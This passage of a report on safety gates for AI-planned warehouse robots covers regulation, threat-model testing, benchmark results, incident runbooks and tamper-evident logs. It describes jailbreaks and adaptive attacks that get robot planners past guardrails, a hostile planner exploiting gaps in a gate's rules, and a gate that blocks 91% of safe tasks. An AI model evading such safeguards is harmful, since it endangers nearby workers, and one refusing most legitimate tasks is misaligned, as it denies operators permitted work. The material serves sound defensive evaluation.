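The Regulation also restricts what the warehouse can do about its highest-ranked adversary, the insider who changes the limits. The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and operators, who include people who maintain, adjust or repair the machine, may not change them in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. Two signatures on a new speed limit would therefore be enough only if the speed was within a range the manufacturer had already assessed.

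A manufacturer must first eliminate hazards or minimise their risks by design, then add protective measures, and finally tell users about any remaining risk. The warehouse's instructions, as well as the designers' files, should therefore list what the gate does not cover. If a machine is only partly complete, some requirements can be met only when an integrator builds it into a larger machine, and the integrator is then responsible for them.

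A gate may itself count as a safety component, because the Regulation lists "software ensuring safety functions" as one. Sentinel's disclaimer suits a research tool, but a company that sold a gate specifically to protect warehouse staff would probably find it hard to rely on a similar one.

### The gap around the model provider

The duties of the planner's supplier are the least settled. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the law moves the technical duties for high-risk AI in machines out of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

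The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. This useful duty may be lost for machinery. Under the amended text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, only a few articles of the Act still apply to machinery, and this one isn't among them. According to a British government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the duties that the Commission must carry over include risk management, technical documentation and the reporting of serious incidents, but not this one.

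The warehouse planner may not even count as high-risk. The memorandum gives two conditions. The AI must be a safety component, which includes any AI whose failure could endanger people, and the machine must be of a type that an outside body must assess. A manufacturer could argue that a planner behind a reliable gate can't endanger anyone. The British government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present.

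The robot's manufacturer and the warehouse should therefore use their contracts to require the provider to give notice before it changes the model, report break-ins promptly, and disclose which outside sources the model consults while planning. A large provider may refuse to negotiate these terms with a single warehouse. The owner would then have to treat the provider's systems as an accepted risk and rely on the gate to limit the harm.

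## How is the gate tested against its threat model?

Each line of the threat model lists a threat and the countermeasure meant to stop it, and a tester checks on the robot whether the countermeasure works. The tester writes down the starting situation, what to do to the robot, and a pass condition, which is a measurable result that decides whether the gate has passed. "The wheels don't turn" is a good pass condition because two people watching the same test would agree on the result, while "the robot handles repeated commands safely" is too vague.

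Testers should set the pass condition before the first run, or they may be tempted to accept whatever the robot did. They should also measure the result outside the gate, for example with a separate sensor on the wheel, instead of relying on the gate's log.

### Two worked examples

One line of the warehouse's threat model concerns a network attacker who records a signed command and sends it again. The countermeasures are the timestamp and the one-time number. With the robot's wheels off the floor, the tester records the remote operator's commands to drive forward at 1.0 m/s and repeats them in three situations:

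- 50 milliseconds later, when the timestamp is still valid and only the one-time number can expose the repeat.
- An hour later, just after the gate has restarted and lost its list of used numbers, so that only the timestamp can expose it.
- An hour later, after the gate has restarted with its clock an hour slow. The old command now looks fresh, so the gate has to refuse everything until it has corrected its clock.

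The gate passes if the wheels never turn in response to 3,000 repeated commands. In the first two situations, new commands from the operator must also get through, because otherwise a crashed gate would pass.

Another line of the threat model covers a laser scanner that freezes and keeps sending its last reading. The countermeasures are the scan counter and a comparison with the wheel sensors. In the test, the robot drives at 1.0 m/s towards a foam dummy. When the dummy is four metres away, a small program between the scanner and the gate starts to repeat the last scan. The counter also stops in half of the runs, but in the other half it keeps increasing, so only the comparison with the wheel sensors can reveal the fault.

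Suppose the gate has 0.3 s to detect the fault (an invented figure). The robot travels 0.3 m in that time. It then travels another 0.1 m during its usual reaction time and 0.25 m while braking, so to pass the test it must stop within 0.65 m. Requiring only that the robot not hit the dummy would be far too lenient, because a gate that took three seconds to detect the fault would still stop the robot 0.65 m short of the dummy.

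This countermeasure also needs a test for false stops. A robot parked in front of a blank wall gets nearly the same scan every time, and the gate must not classify this as a frozen scanner.

Other lines become tests in the same way:

| Line of the threat model | Test | Pass condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The planner orders a dangerous speed | Send a signed command for 1.5 m/s with the dummy two metres ahead | The robot drives at 0.75 m/s or less |
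| The gate crashes | Cut the power to the gate's processor at 1.0 m/s | The robot stops within 0.45 m |
| An insider loosens a limit | Submit a higher speed limit with one signature | The old limit still applies |
| An attacker floods the gate | Send 2,000 forged commands a second | No forged command moves the robot, and an authenticated stop request still works |
| Somebody opens the robot (excluded) | Break the casing's seal without telling the staff | The staff report it at the next shift change |

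The last row tests an exclusion. The gate plays no part in it, but the threat model relies on the staff to check the seal.

### Test methods

In malformed-input testing, also called fuzzing, a program sends the gate thousands of damaged commands, with missing fields, impossible numbers or text where a number belongs. The gate should refuse each one and keep running. Random damage also breaks the signature, so even a command that passes the format check fails the signature check, and the later checks go untested. To test them, the tester needs a test key to sign the damaged commands. Sentinel's developer considers a lock-up caused by malformed traffic one of the two main risks to the open-source hardware gate, and plans to publish the number of lock-ups, with a target of zero.

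Fault injection means breaking something on purpose, such as freezing the scanner or cutting a cable. Testers should also inject faults at awkward moments, for example by crashing the gate while the arm holds a bin over a shelf.

Simulation can cover far more situations than anyone could set up in a real aisle. Over thousands of runs, the simulator varies the packer's position and walking speed, the load, and the floor's grip. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its runs near the boundary between success and failure instead of working through fixed scenarios. This should find weak spots sooner, but it also means that the share of runs that fail can't be taken as the robot's failure rate in ordinary work.

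A simulation may also run the gate faster than its real processor can. A hardware-in-the-loop test avoids this by connecting the real gate and motor controllers to a computer that simulates the rest of the robot and the warehouse. The gate receives simulated scans over its real cable and has to respond in real time. Nobody can be hurt in a collision because the robot's body and surroundings are simulated.

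The final tests need the whole robot. For dangerous tests, Liu and colleagues recommend a safety cage, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports tests of a library robot that aimed for 0.3 m/s when it drove itself. Under remote control, it drove faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force, which testing only its autonomous mode would have missed.

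A tester can also send the same commands to two copies of the gate and compare their verdicts. Invariant's source code (Docs.rs, *invariant-firewall*) includes a command for this, modelled on the two-channel pattern in IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics. Two copies of the same program contain the same bugs, so a disagreement would point to a hardware fault, a corrupted file or a result that depends on timing. Comparing two versions written by separate teams would also expose some programming errors, but both versions would still enforce a wrong speed limit if the specification contained one.

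### Escapes, false stops, delay and recovery

A test report should give escapes, false stops, delay and recovery together. The number of escapes is misleading on its own, because a gate that refuses every command lets through none of 1,000 harmful commands but also refuses all of 1,000 harmless ones, so the robot never moves.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It tested six gates built by other teams, using 300 harmful household instructions, disguised with five kinds of jailbreak, and 300 safe ones, all in a simulator. The table gives results for three of the gates with GPT-4o as the planner.

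| Gate | Attacks it never interrupted | Attacks that ended in harm | Safe instructions blocked | Gate's own time per safe task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | All | 47.7% | None | None |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading only the request | 40.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% | Under 1 s |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules for each action | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | Almost none |
| RoboSafe, model-written rules for each action | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 22.8 s |

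RoboSafe had by far the fewest escapes, but with it the robot completed only 11% of the safe tasks, compared with 65% without a gate. Wang and colleagues also ranked the gates by the average of five measures, and this version of Llama Guard came first even though it missed 40% of the attacks. The owner of a robot that works near people would probably not accept that many missed attacks in exchange for better scores on the other measures.

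In many gates, moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) adjusted several guards until each flagged 7 of 71 harmless robot instructions. The robot model still completed the task unflagged in 13% to 62% of runs, depending on the guard, for one group of instructions that only implied harm. At the same settings, the guards flagged up to 13 instructions in a separate control set of 51 harmless ones. A designer could make any of these guards look good by quoting escapes from a strict setting and false stops from a lenient one, so all four figures must come from the same setting.

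Tests of the gate's delay should report both the median and the worst case. Suppose a gate usually takes 2 ms but takes 300 ms for one command in 1,000 (invented figures). At 100 commands a second, a 300 ms delay would occur about every ten seconds. The median would still be 2 ms, even though the robot would either keep stopping or act on old distance readings. Sentinel's developer plans to publish the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles. Even the 99th percentile leaves out the slowest 1% of commands, or about one a second at this rate.

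Testers should measure delay on commands that the gate allows, because blocked tasks end early, which makes a gate that refuses more tasks look faster. Wang and colleagues included blocked tasks in their overall timing, and one gate appeared to make the robot 4% faster.

Recovery is the share of stops after which the robot returns to work safely, and how long that takes. In the scanner test, the robot should resume only with a new command once the readings are live again. If it continues with the old command, it fails, even if it stopped in time.

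### What do zero escapes prove?

Suppose a gate lets through a share *p* of harmful commands, and each test draws a command independently from the same mix. The chance that *n* tests produce no escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. With any higher rate, a clean result would have been less likely than that:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

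Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Tests without an escape | 95% upper limit on the escape rate |
| --- | --- |
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 15 million | 0.00002% |

Grover's 15 trials fall in the first row, though the paper gives 20% because it uses a slightly different interval. SafeGate's 100 unsafe tasks fall in the second. Even with the 3,000 repeated commands in the warehouse test, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, which is high for a machine that acts all day. If a hostile planner sent one harmful command a second, 3.6 an hour could get through. The last row is the size of a simulation campaign that Invariant's code can plan, though the code comes with no results.

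The formula also applies to false stops. RoboGuard's planner completed all ten kinds of harmless task in its designers' tests. If each kind counts as one test, the true rate of false stops could be as high as 26%.

Similar tests provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests on a real robot, which gives an upper limit of 8% on its failure rate. But the requests covered seven behaviours, each worded in five ways. If the wording made no difference, there were effectively only seven tests, and the limit is 35%.

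If an escape does occur, the designers should fix the cause and start counting again, because the earlier results describe a different gate.

The limit is useful for faults that occur at random in the same mix as in the test. A scanner freezes at random moments, for example, so if the test covers the speeds and distances of ordinary work, its result should carry over. An adversary, however, can choose which commands to send. One command in ten million falls into the gap in the rules described earlier, so 3,000 random tests have a 0.03% chance of finding it, but a hostile planner that knows about the gap can use it repeatedly.

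Testers therefore have to search too. They should have the gate's design and source code, and report how long they searched and with what access. A search that finds nothing shows only that that team failed with the effort and access it had. In Ravichandran and colleagues' tests, each attack that adapted to RoboGuard used only 15 calls to a language model, while a determined attacker could make thousands.

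### What published evaluations measure and omit

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broader published tests. Its three gates use a fast model to score each task, each action, and each release or pour, and they block anything with a low score. Each planner ran 92 simulated tasks three times. GPT-6 Astra caused harm or came close to it in 11.2% of runs without the gates and in none with them. The share of runs that were safe and successful rose slightly, from 79.0% to 80.8%. On a physical arm, four planners caused no harm in 13 runs each, which puts an upper limit of 21% on the harm rate for any one of them.

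These harm rates describe the whole system, including the planner. With an alternative scoring model, the first gate blocked only 4 of 87 runs with a harmful task, yet Astra caused no harm in any of them. The planner had received the same safety rules as the gates, and its own refusals probably explain why most of the unblocked runs caused no harm. A hostile planner would ignore those rules, so the result is weak evidence of how the gates would perform against one.

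Zhu and colleagues couldn't measure false stops for individual actions, because blocked actions never ran and nobody labelled them as safe or harmful. With the two strongest GPT planners, more than 99.9% of the actions the gates approved were safe. But a gate that approves everything would score nearly as well if the planner proposes almost nothing harmful. The paper gives only average delays, with the gates adding 1.7% to simulated runs of about four minutes.

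Other designers leave out more. SafeGate's report covers escapes and false stops but not delays. AuthGuard-R scored perfectly on hijacked actions but was tested on only seven legitimate ones. RoboGuard's designers counted language-model calls and tokens instead of seconds. Wang and colleagues measured 7.6 seconds per safe task.

Tests by outsiders can also produce a different escape rate for a gate. In RoboGuard's original tests, one kind of attack succeeded 2.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that 29% of attempts of that kind ended in harm. Both they and SafeGate's designers used different hazards and surroundings, so neither team repeated the original experiment. Still, a buyer can't assume that the 2.3% rate will hold in another building.

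RoboSafe's miss rate also varied with the planner, from 7.2% of the attacks with GPT-4o to 22.5% with DeepSeek-V3.2. The only results so far for SafeGate, AuthGuard-R and LEASH appear to come from their own designers.

Most of these tests cover only harmful requests and misleading text. Their largest omission is that they don't include a replayed command, a frozen scanner, a crashed gate or an insider with a valid key. A gate could therefore score well on all of them and still fail most of the tests in the warehouse's table.

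Sentinel's developer has proposed but not yet adopted a better standard of evidence. Each release would come with the gate's configuration and software version, the number of trials, the outcomes, the delays and a log that reveals later edits. Other laboratories could rerun the tests with one command, and any change to the code that enforces the limits would require new tests. The warehouse's owner could ask any supplier for the same material, and should also repeat the tests when the planner changes.

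## How do incident runbooks turn the threat model into a response?

A runbook is the prepared response to one threat in the threat model. It must specify the sign that the threat is occurring, how severe the threat is, the immediate action, the person in charge, the evidence to keep, the condition for restarting the robot, and what to change in the threat model afterwards.

Designers have to decide beforehand which immediate actions the robot takes automatically and which need human judgement. *How Physical AI Challenges Traditional Security Assumptions for Autonomous Systems*, a blog post by the security company VicOne, points out that a compromised input can change a robot's movement within its next control cycle, whereas people may need minutes or longer to investigate an alert and agree on a response. At 1.0 m/s, the warehouse robot travels 120 metres in two minutes.

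### NIST's incident guidance

The third revision of SP 800-61, the general guide to incident response from the US standards institute NIST, organises the work under six functions (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*). Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which includes writing the threat model and the runbooks. Detect covers the sign of an incident, Respond covers the immediate action and the evidence, and Recover covers the restart. Changes to the threat model belong to the Improvement category, which takes lessons from all six functions.

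The guide's previous version, from 2012, left most lessons until an incident was over. Nelson and colleagues explain that recovery at that time usually took a day or two but now often takes weeks or months, so staff should share lessons as soon as they learn them. If the night shift discovers that the arm's brake release sticks, the morning shift needs to know before the investigation ends.

The guide covers only cybersecurity events, but a robot's runbook has to start from a symptom whose cause may be dust or an intruder. NIST's separate guide for operational technology, SP 800-82, fits the warehouse better because it covers computers that control physical equipment and addresses their special performance, reliability and safety requirements. The safety requirements matter during an incident because switching off a robot can injure someone, which switching off an office computer rarely does.

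The warehouse could borrow the four severity levels in *Fleet SRE and Incident Response for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026), a set of research notes on driverless vehicles. Level 0 covers injuries, uncontrolled motion and a credible takeover by an attacker. Level 1 covers repeated near misses and failures that prevent supervision. Level 2 covers problems that disrupt the work while the safety limits still hold, and level 3 covers a contained problem in one machine. Staff who are unsure should choose the more serious level and downgrade it later.

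The four runbooks below are illustrations, and their thresholds are invented.

### A burst of commands with invalid signatures

| Item | Runbook |
| --- | --- |
| Sign | More than 20 invalid signatures in ten seconds |
| Severity | 2, or 1 if the commands started on the robot's own computer |
| Robot, in milliseconds | Refuses each command, limits traffic from that source and continues to accept valid commands |
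| People, in minutes | Find out where the commands come from. Unplug any device in the service socket. Stop the robot if its own computer is the source |
| People, in days | Close the route the sender used and check other robots for the same commands |
| In charge | On-call engineer |
| Evidence | Refused commands, the connector they arrived through, a recording of network traffic |
| Restart, if stopped | The engineer has found the source, and ten minutes have passed without an invalid signature |
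| Threat model | Review the network attacker's likelihood, or add the fault that caused the burst |

A burst of commands that fail the gate's check shouldn't by itself stop the robot, because anyone who could send such commands could then stop it remotely. The cause may also be innocent, such as an engineer giving the robot's computer a new key and forgetting to register it with the gate. Every genuine command would then fail the check, and the robot would stop anyway when its permission to move expired.

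A recording of the wireless traffic helps separate these cases. If it contains a matching burst, the commands probably arrived wirelessly. If it doesn't, and nothing is plugged into the service socket, they probably came from the robot's computer. *RoboShield*, one developer's project, runs on a separate device and monitors robot messages for unknown senders and floods of drive commands, so it could give an earlier warning.

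### Disagreement between sensors

| Item | Runbook |
| --- | --- |
| Sign | The wheel sensors measure movement, but the scanner's distances don't change to match |
| Severity | 3, or 1 if it happens on two robots in one shift |
| Robot, in milliseconds | Brakes, keeps the gripper shut if it holds a bin, and refuses new drive commands |
| People, in minutes | Keep others away, photograph the scanner, then look for dirt, damage or an obstruction |
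| People, in days | Compare the raw readings and check the calibration files against their signed originals |
| In charge | Shift supervisor, then the maintenance engineer |
| Evidence | The last 60 seconds of readings from both sensors, photographs, calibration files |
| Restart | The scanner correctly measures a dummy at two known distances, and somebody sends a new command |
| Threat model | Update the fault's frequency, or add the way somebody interfered with the scanner |

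Responders photograph the scanner before wiping it because wiping may remove the only evidence of what blocked it. They need that evidence because an accidental blockage, such as a packer's coat, calls for different changes than a deliberately placed sticker.

Two robots that show the same symptom in one shift may both be dusty, or they may have received the same bad calibration file. The possibility of a bad file justifies the higher severity level until an engineer has checked.

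### Loss of the gate's heartbeat

| Item | Runbook |
| --- | --- |
| Sign | The motor controllers receive no heartbeat for 200 ms |
| Severity | 1, or 0 if the robot keeps moving |
| Robot, in milliseconds | The motor controllers' watchdog brings the robot to the safe state named in the last heartbeat |
| People, in minutes | Check for anyone trapped, secure the load, and leave the gate's processor switched on |
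| People, in days | Copy its memory, find the cause of the crash, and compare its software with the signed original |
| In charge | Safety officer |
| Evidence | The processor's memory, the last commands it received, the motor controllers' record of the stop |
| Restart | The engineers have fixed the cause or replaced the processor, and the robot passes a stopping test in an empty aisle |
| Threat model | Add the cause, and add the last commands to the malformed-input tests |

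If the robot keeps moving, somebody should press the emergency stop immediately, whatever that does to the evidence.

The software comparison needs a separate computer. Invariant's source code on Docs.rs includes a command that checks whether the program itself is intact. This check can reveal a damaged file, but an attacker who has replaced the program can make the new version report that it is intact.

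Invariant also has modules for monitoring its own integrity and automating incident response. Automation suits tasks in the first minutes of this runbook, such as alerting the supervisor and saving the motor controllers' record. A person at the scene still has to find out whether someone is trapped.

### A suspected stolen signing key

Suppose that a laptop with the remote operator's signing key goes missing.

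| Item | Runbook |
| --- | --- |
| Sign | The laptop is missing, or a gate's log contains commands that the operator's log lacks |
| Severity | 1, or 0 if somebody has used the key |
| Robot, in milliseconds | Nothing unusual, because the signatures are valid. The ordinary limits still apply |
| People, in minutes | Two people revoke the key on every robot that accepts it, and staff stop any robot that doesn't confirm |
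| People, in days | Review everything signed with the key since the operator last had the laptop, and issue a new key |
| In charge | Security lead |
| Evidence | The gates' logs, the operator's log, the list of keys before and after the change |
| Restart | Each stopped robot refuses a test command signed with the old key |
| Threat model | Record how the thief got the key and how long revocation took |

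Revoking a stolen key doesn't undo what somebody has already signed with it. A supervisor's key could have authorised missions that are still valid, and an engineer's key could have supplied one of the two signatures for a new key. The security lead therefore has to look for anything signed with the stolen key that remains valid after revocation.

A robot that was charging with its radio off won't have received the revocation. Its gate should fetch the current list of revoked keys when it starts, and refuse remote driving commands until it has the list.

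The response depends on which key is missing. A thief who had the gate's approval key and reached the motor bus could approve any movement, so the robot should stay out of service until the key is replaced on the gate and in the motor controllers. If the manufacturer lost the key that signs updates, every customer would have the same problem. For such a case, Shyft's *Incident Response*, a software project's procedure for lost and stolen keys, makes the project responsible for revoking keys and informing people, and users responsible for assessing the effects on their own systems.

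Nelson and colleagues recommend written procedures for processes that may be needed in an emergency, such as redeploying an organisation's main authentication system. The robot equivalent is replacing keys, and a warehouse that tries this for the first time during an incident is likely to lock out its own operator.

### When containment causes harm

Stopping the robot is usually the first step in containing an incident, but a stopped robot can still block a fire exit or pin somebody against a shelf. In the runbook, checking where the robot stopped should therefore come before investigating why it stopped.

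Skild AI's *Incident response*, a procedure on an unofficial site that may not match the company's own practice, recommends stopping a legged robot with a software stop that lets it sit down, and keeping the emergency stop for dramatic hazards. If the robot has already fallen, staff should press the emergency stop, leave the robot where it is until the power is off, and inspect it before restarting, because a fall can loosen cables inside the body without visible damage outside.

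In the warehouse, the remote operator's stop button uses the same wireless link as the intruder. If a security team cuts that link, as it would disconnect a suspicious computer in an office, the operator can no longer stop the robot. Unless the gate also requires a regular signal from the supervisor, the robot may finish its current step, which could mean driving another 30 metres. It is safer to stop the robots first, have someone in the aisle confirm that they have stopped, and then cut the link. With a separate radio channel that can carry only a stop command, the team could cut the link immediately and the operator could still stop the robots.

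Restarting a crashed computer often gets it working again but clears its memory, which may hold the command that caused the crash, the latest scans and any malicious program that was never saved to disk. Staff under pressure to resume deliveries will be tempted to restart anyway. The designers can help preserve this evidence by wiring the emergency stop to cut power to the motors but not to the gate's processor, and by having the gate continuously save the last minute of its data to permanent storage.

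An attacker who controls one robot may be able to reach the others. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, warns that an attack exploiting the Unitree wireless flaw described earlier can spread from one robot to others nearby. In a fleet of 12, responders therefore first check which other robots share the affected robot's software version, keys or network.

Stopping all 12 robots for every alert would be costly, and staff would learn to ignore the alerts. It would also let an attacker halt the warehouse by interfering with a single robot. The Robot Report describes systems that contain the affected path without unnecessarily stopping the whole fleet. But stopping too few robots lets the attacker exploit the same flaw in those still running. *Fleet SRE and Incident Response for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* lists both errors, and suggests searching the fleet by software version,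 site and hardware to decide which robots to stop.

Robots that share a suspect software version but show no symptoms can keep running at a reduced speed limit if the suspect software is the planner's. If it is the gate's, they should stop, because the reduced limit would depend on the suspect software.

### Who may override the gate?

For the warehouse robot, nobody should be able to make the motors accept a command that the gate has refused. Staff still need ways to stop, move and repair the robot, each with its own authority and record:

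| Action | Who may do it | What the record contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the robot | Anyone beside it, or an authenticated remote sender | The time and the button, sensor or sender |
| Free a trapped person with the brake release | Anyone nearby | Joint movement without an approval, and a written account afterwards |
| Drive in maintenance mode | A trained engineer at the robot | Name, reason, start, end and temporary limits |
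| Change a limit or register a key | Two authorised people, within the range the manufacturer assessed | Both signatures, with the old and new values |
| Return the robot to service | Safety officer | The restart condition and the evidence that the robot meets it |

At the maintenance speed of 0.1 m/s suggested earlier, an engineer needs 20 seconds to clear a two-metre doorway. That is probably quick enough that nobody needs a faster mode with fewer checks.

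The planner isn't in the table. RCAN's *Safety Conformance* never allows an AI model to change the safety limits, disable distance monitoring or alter an emergency stop. It also forbids automatic recovery and requires a log entry, with the time and source, for every emergency stop and every time somebody clears one.

NIST's guide says that an organisation's policy should state which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. It gives shutting down critical services as an example of a decision that may belong to senior management. That could suit a decision to stop the entire fleet for several days, but a supervisor who sees a robot heading for a packer can't wait for a manager's approval. The safety officer should decide whether the robot is fit to return, and should not also be responsible for meeting the day's delivery target.

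### What can a tamper-evident log prove?

After a collision, a safety investigator may want to know which limits were in force, which rule the gate applied, and whether anyone has edited either record since. A participant in the forum thread *The accountability gap in ROS2* argues that an investigator can establish this from an ordinary log file only by trusting the robot's operator, but can establish it from a signed chain of entries without that trust.

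Each entry in such a chain contains the hash of the entry before it. If *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n* and H is the hash function, then

*h*ₙ = H(*e*ₙ ‖ *h*ₙ₋₁)

where ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. Suppose entry 40 records that the gate approved 1.0 m/s, and somebody changes this to 0.3 m/s. The hash of entry 40 changes and no longer matches the value stored in entry 41. To hide the edit, the forger has to recalculate entry 41 and every later one.

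An intruder who controls the gate can do that in moments, and can probably sign the new entries with the gate's key. The gate therefore has to send its latest hash regularly to a machine that the intruder doesn't control. If it does so every minute, an intruder can rewrite only the entries since the last copy without being detected. The copies also reveal when someone has deleted the end of the log, which the chain alone can't show because a shortened chain is still consistent. Invariant's Merkle root, described earlier, can serve the same purpose as the latest hash. EdgeSentry offers a software library of hash chains and digital signatures for devices, including robots.

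With an outside copy, the chain can prove that an entry existed when the copy was made and hasn't changed since. It can't prove that the entry was true, because the log preserves false scanner readings in the same way as correct ones. It also can't reveal an event that the gate never logged, and an approval doesn't prove that the wheels turned.

Records from other parts of the system fill some of these gaps. An intruder on the robot can't edit a recording made on the network. But Ripka (2026), in *When an AI Agent Moves a Machine, What Can the Network Prove?*, cautions that such a recording can show requests, responses and their timing at one point on the network, and usually can't prove what happened inside the model, the controller or the motor. After a collision, an investigator would want the gate's log, the network recording and an independent measurement of the wheels. Each verdict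 in the gate's log should also include a hash of the limits and software then in use, so the investigator can identify the rule behind an approved speed.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

Some incidents have to be reported outside the company within a day. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to products with digital elements, and the duty falls on the manufacturer. It covers two kinds of event: an attacker actively exploiting a vulnerability in the product, and a severe incident that affects the product's security. The deadlines in Article 14 are:

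| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the 72-hour notification |

These are upper limits, and the first two reports are due "without undue delay". If a manufacturer learns of a severe incident at 09:00 on Monday 2 November 2026, the early warning is due by 09:00 on Tuesday and the notification by 09:00 on Thursday. If it sends the notification that Thursday, the final report is due by 5 December.

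An incident is severe if it harms or could harm the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it has led or could lead to malicious code in the product or a user's systems. Theft of the manufacturer's update key would almost certainly qualify. A burst of forged commands that the gate refused probably would not qualify, unless it revealed a vulnerability that somebody was exploiting.

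The manufacturer reports through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the platform opened on 11 September 2026, the day the reporting duty took effect. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the early warning does not require a complete analysis, and that the duty also covers products already on the market.

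The national team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lets the team delay this if spreading the details would do more harm than good and, for example, the manufacturer expects to have a fix within 72 hours. The manufacturer must still inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

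As a user, the warehouse has no reporting duty under Article 14, but its staff may be the first to notice an attack. Its runbooks should include the manufacturer's emergency contact and a time limit for calling it. The warehouse may also report voluntarily to the national team, which must then tell the manufacturer about any exploited vulnerability or severe incident.

### Do robot runbooks work?

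There is very little evidence on whether runbooks help. No published trial appears to have compared robot incidents handled with and without a runbook, or measured whether runbooks prevent injuries. NIST's guide contains recommendations rather than test results. The severity levels above come from one set of notes on vehicles, and VicOne, which sells security products for robots, illustrates its argument with hypothetical scenarios.

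A warehouse can gather some evidence itself through drills. *Fleet SRE and Incident Response for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* recommends quarterly drills for the most serious incidents. In a heartbeat drill, an observer could cut power to the gate in an empty aisle, measure how long staff take to reach the robot, and note whether they keep others away and whether anyone restarts it before saving the evidence.

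Four successful drills in a year would be weak evidence that the response works. By the formula used earlier for escapes, the true failure rate could be as high as 53%, and staff who expect a drill probably perform better than they would on an ordinary night shift. The drills are more useful for finding mistakes in the runbook, such as a telephone number that nobody answers or a step that needs a key locked in an office.
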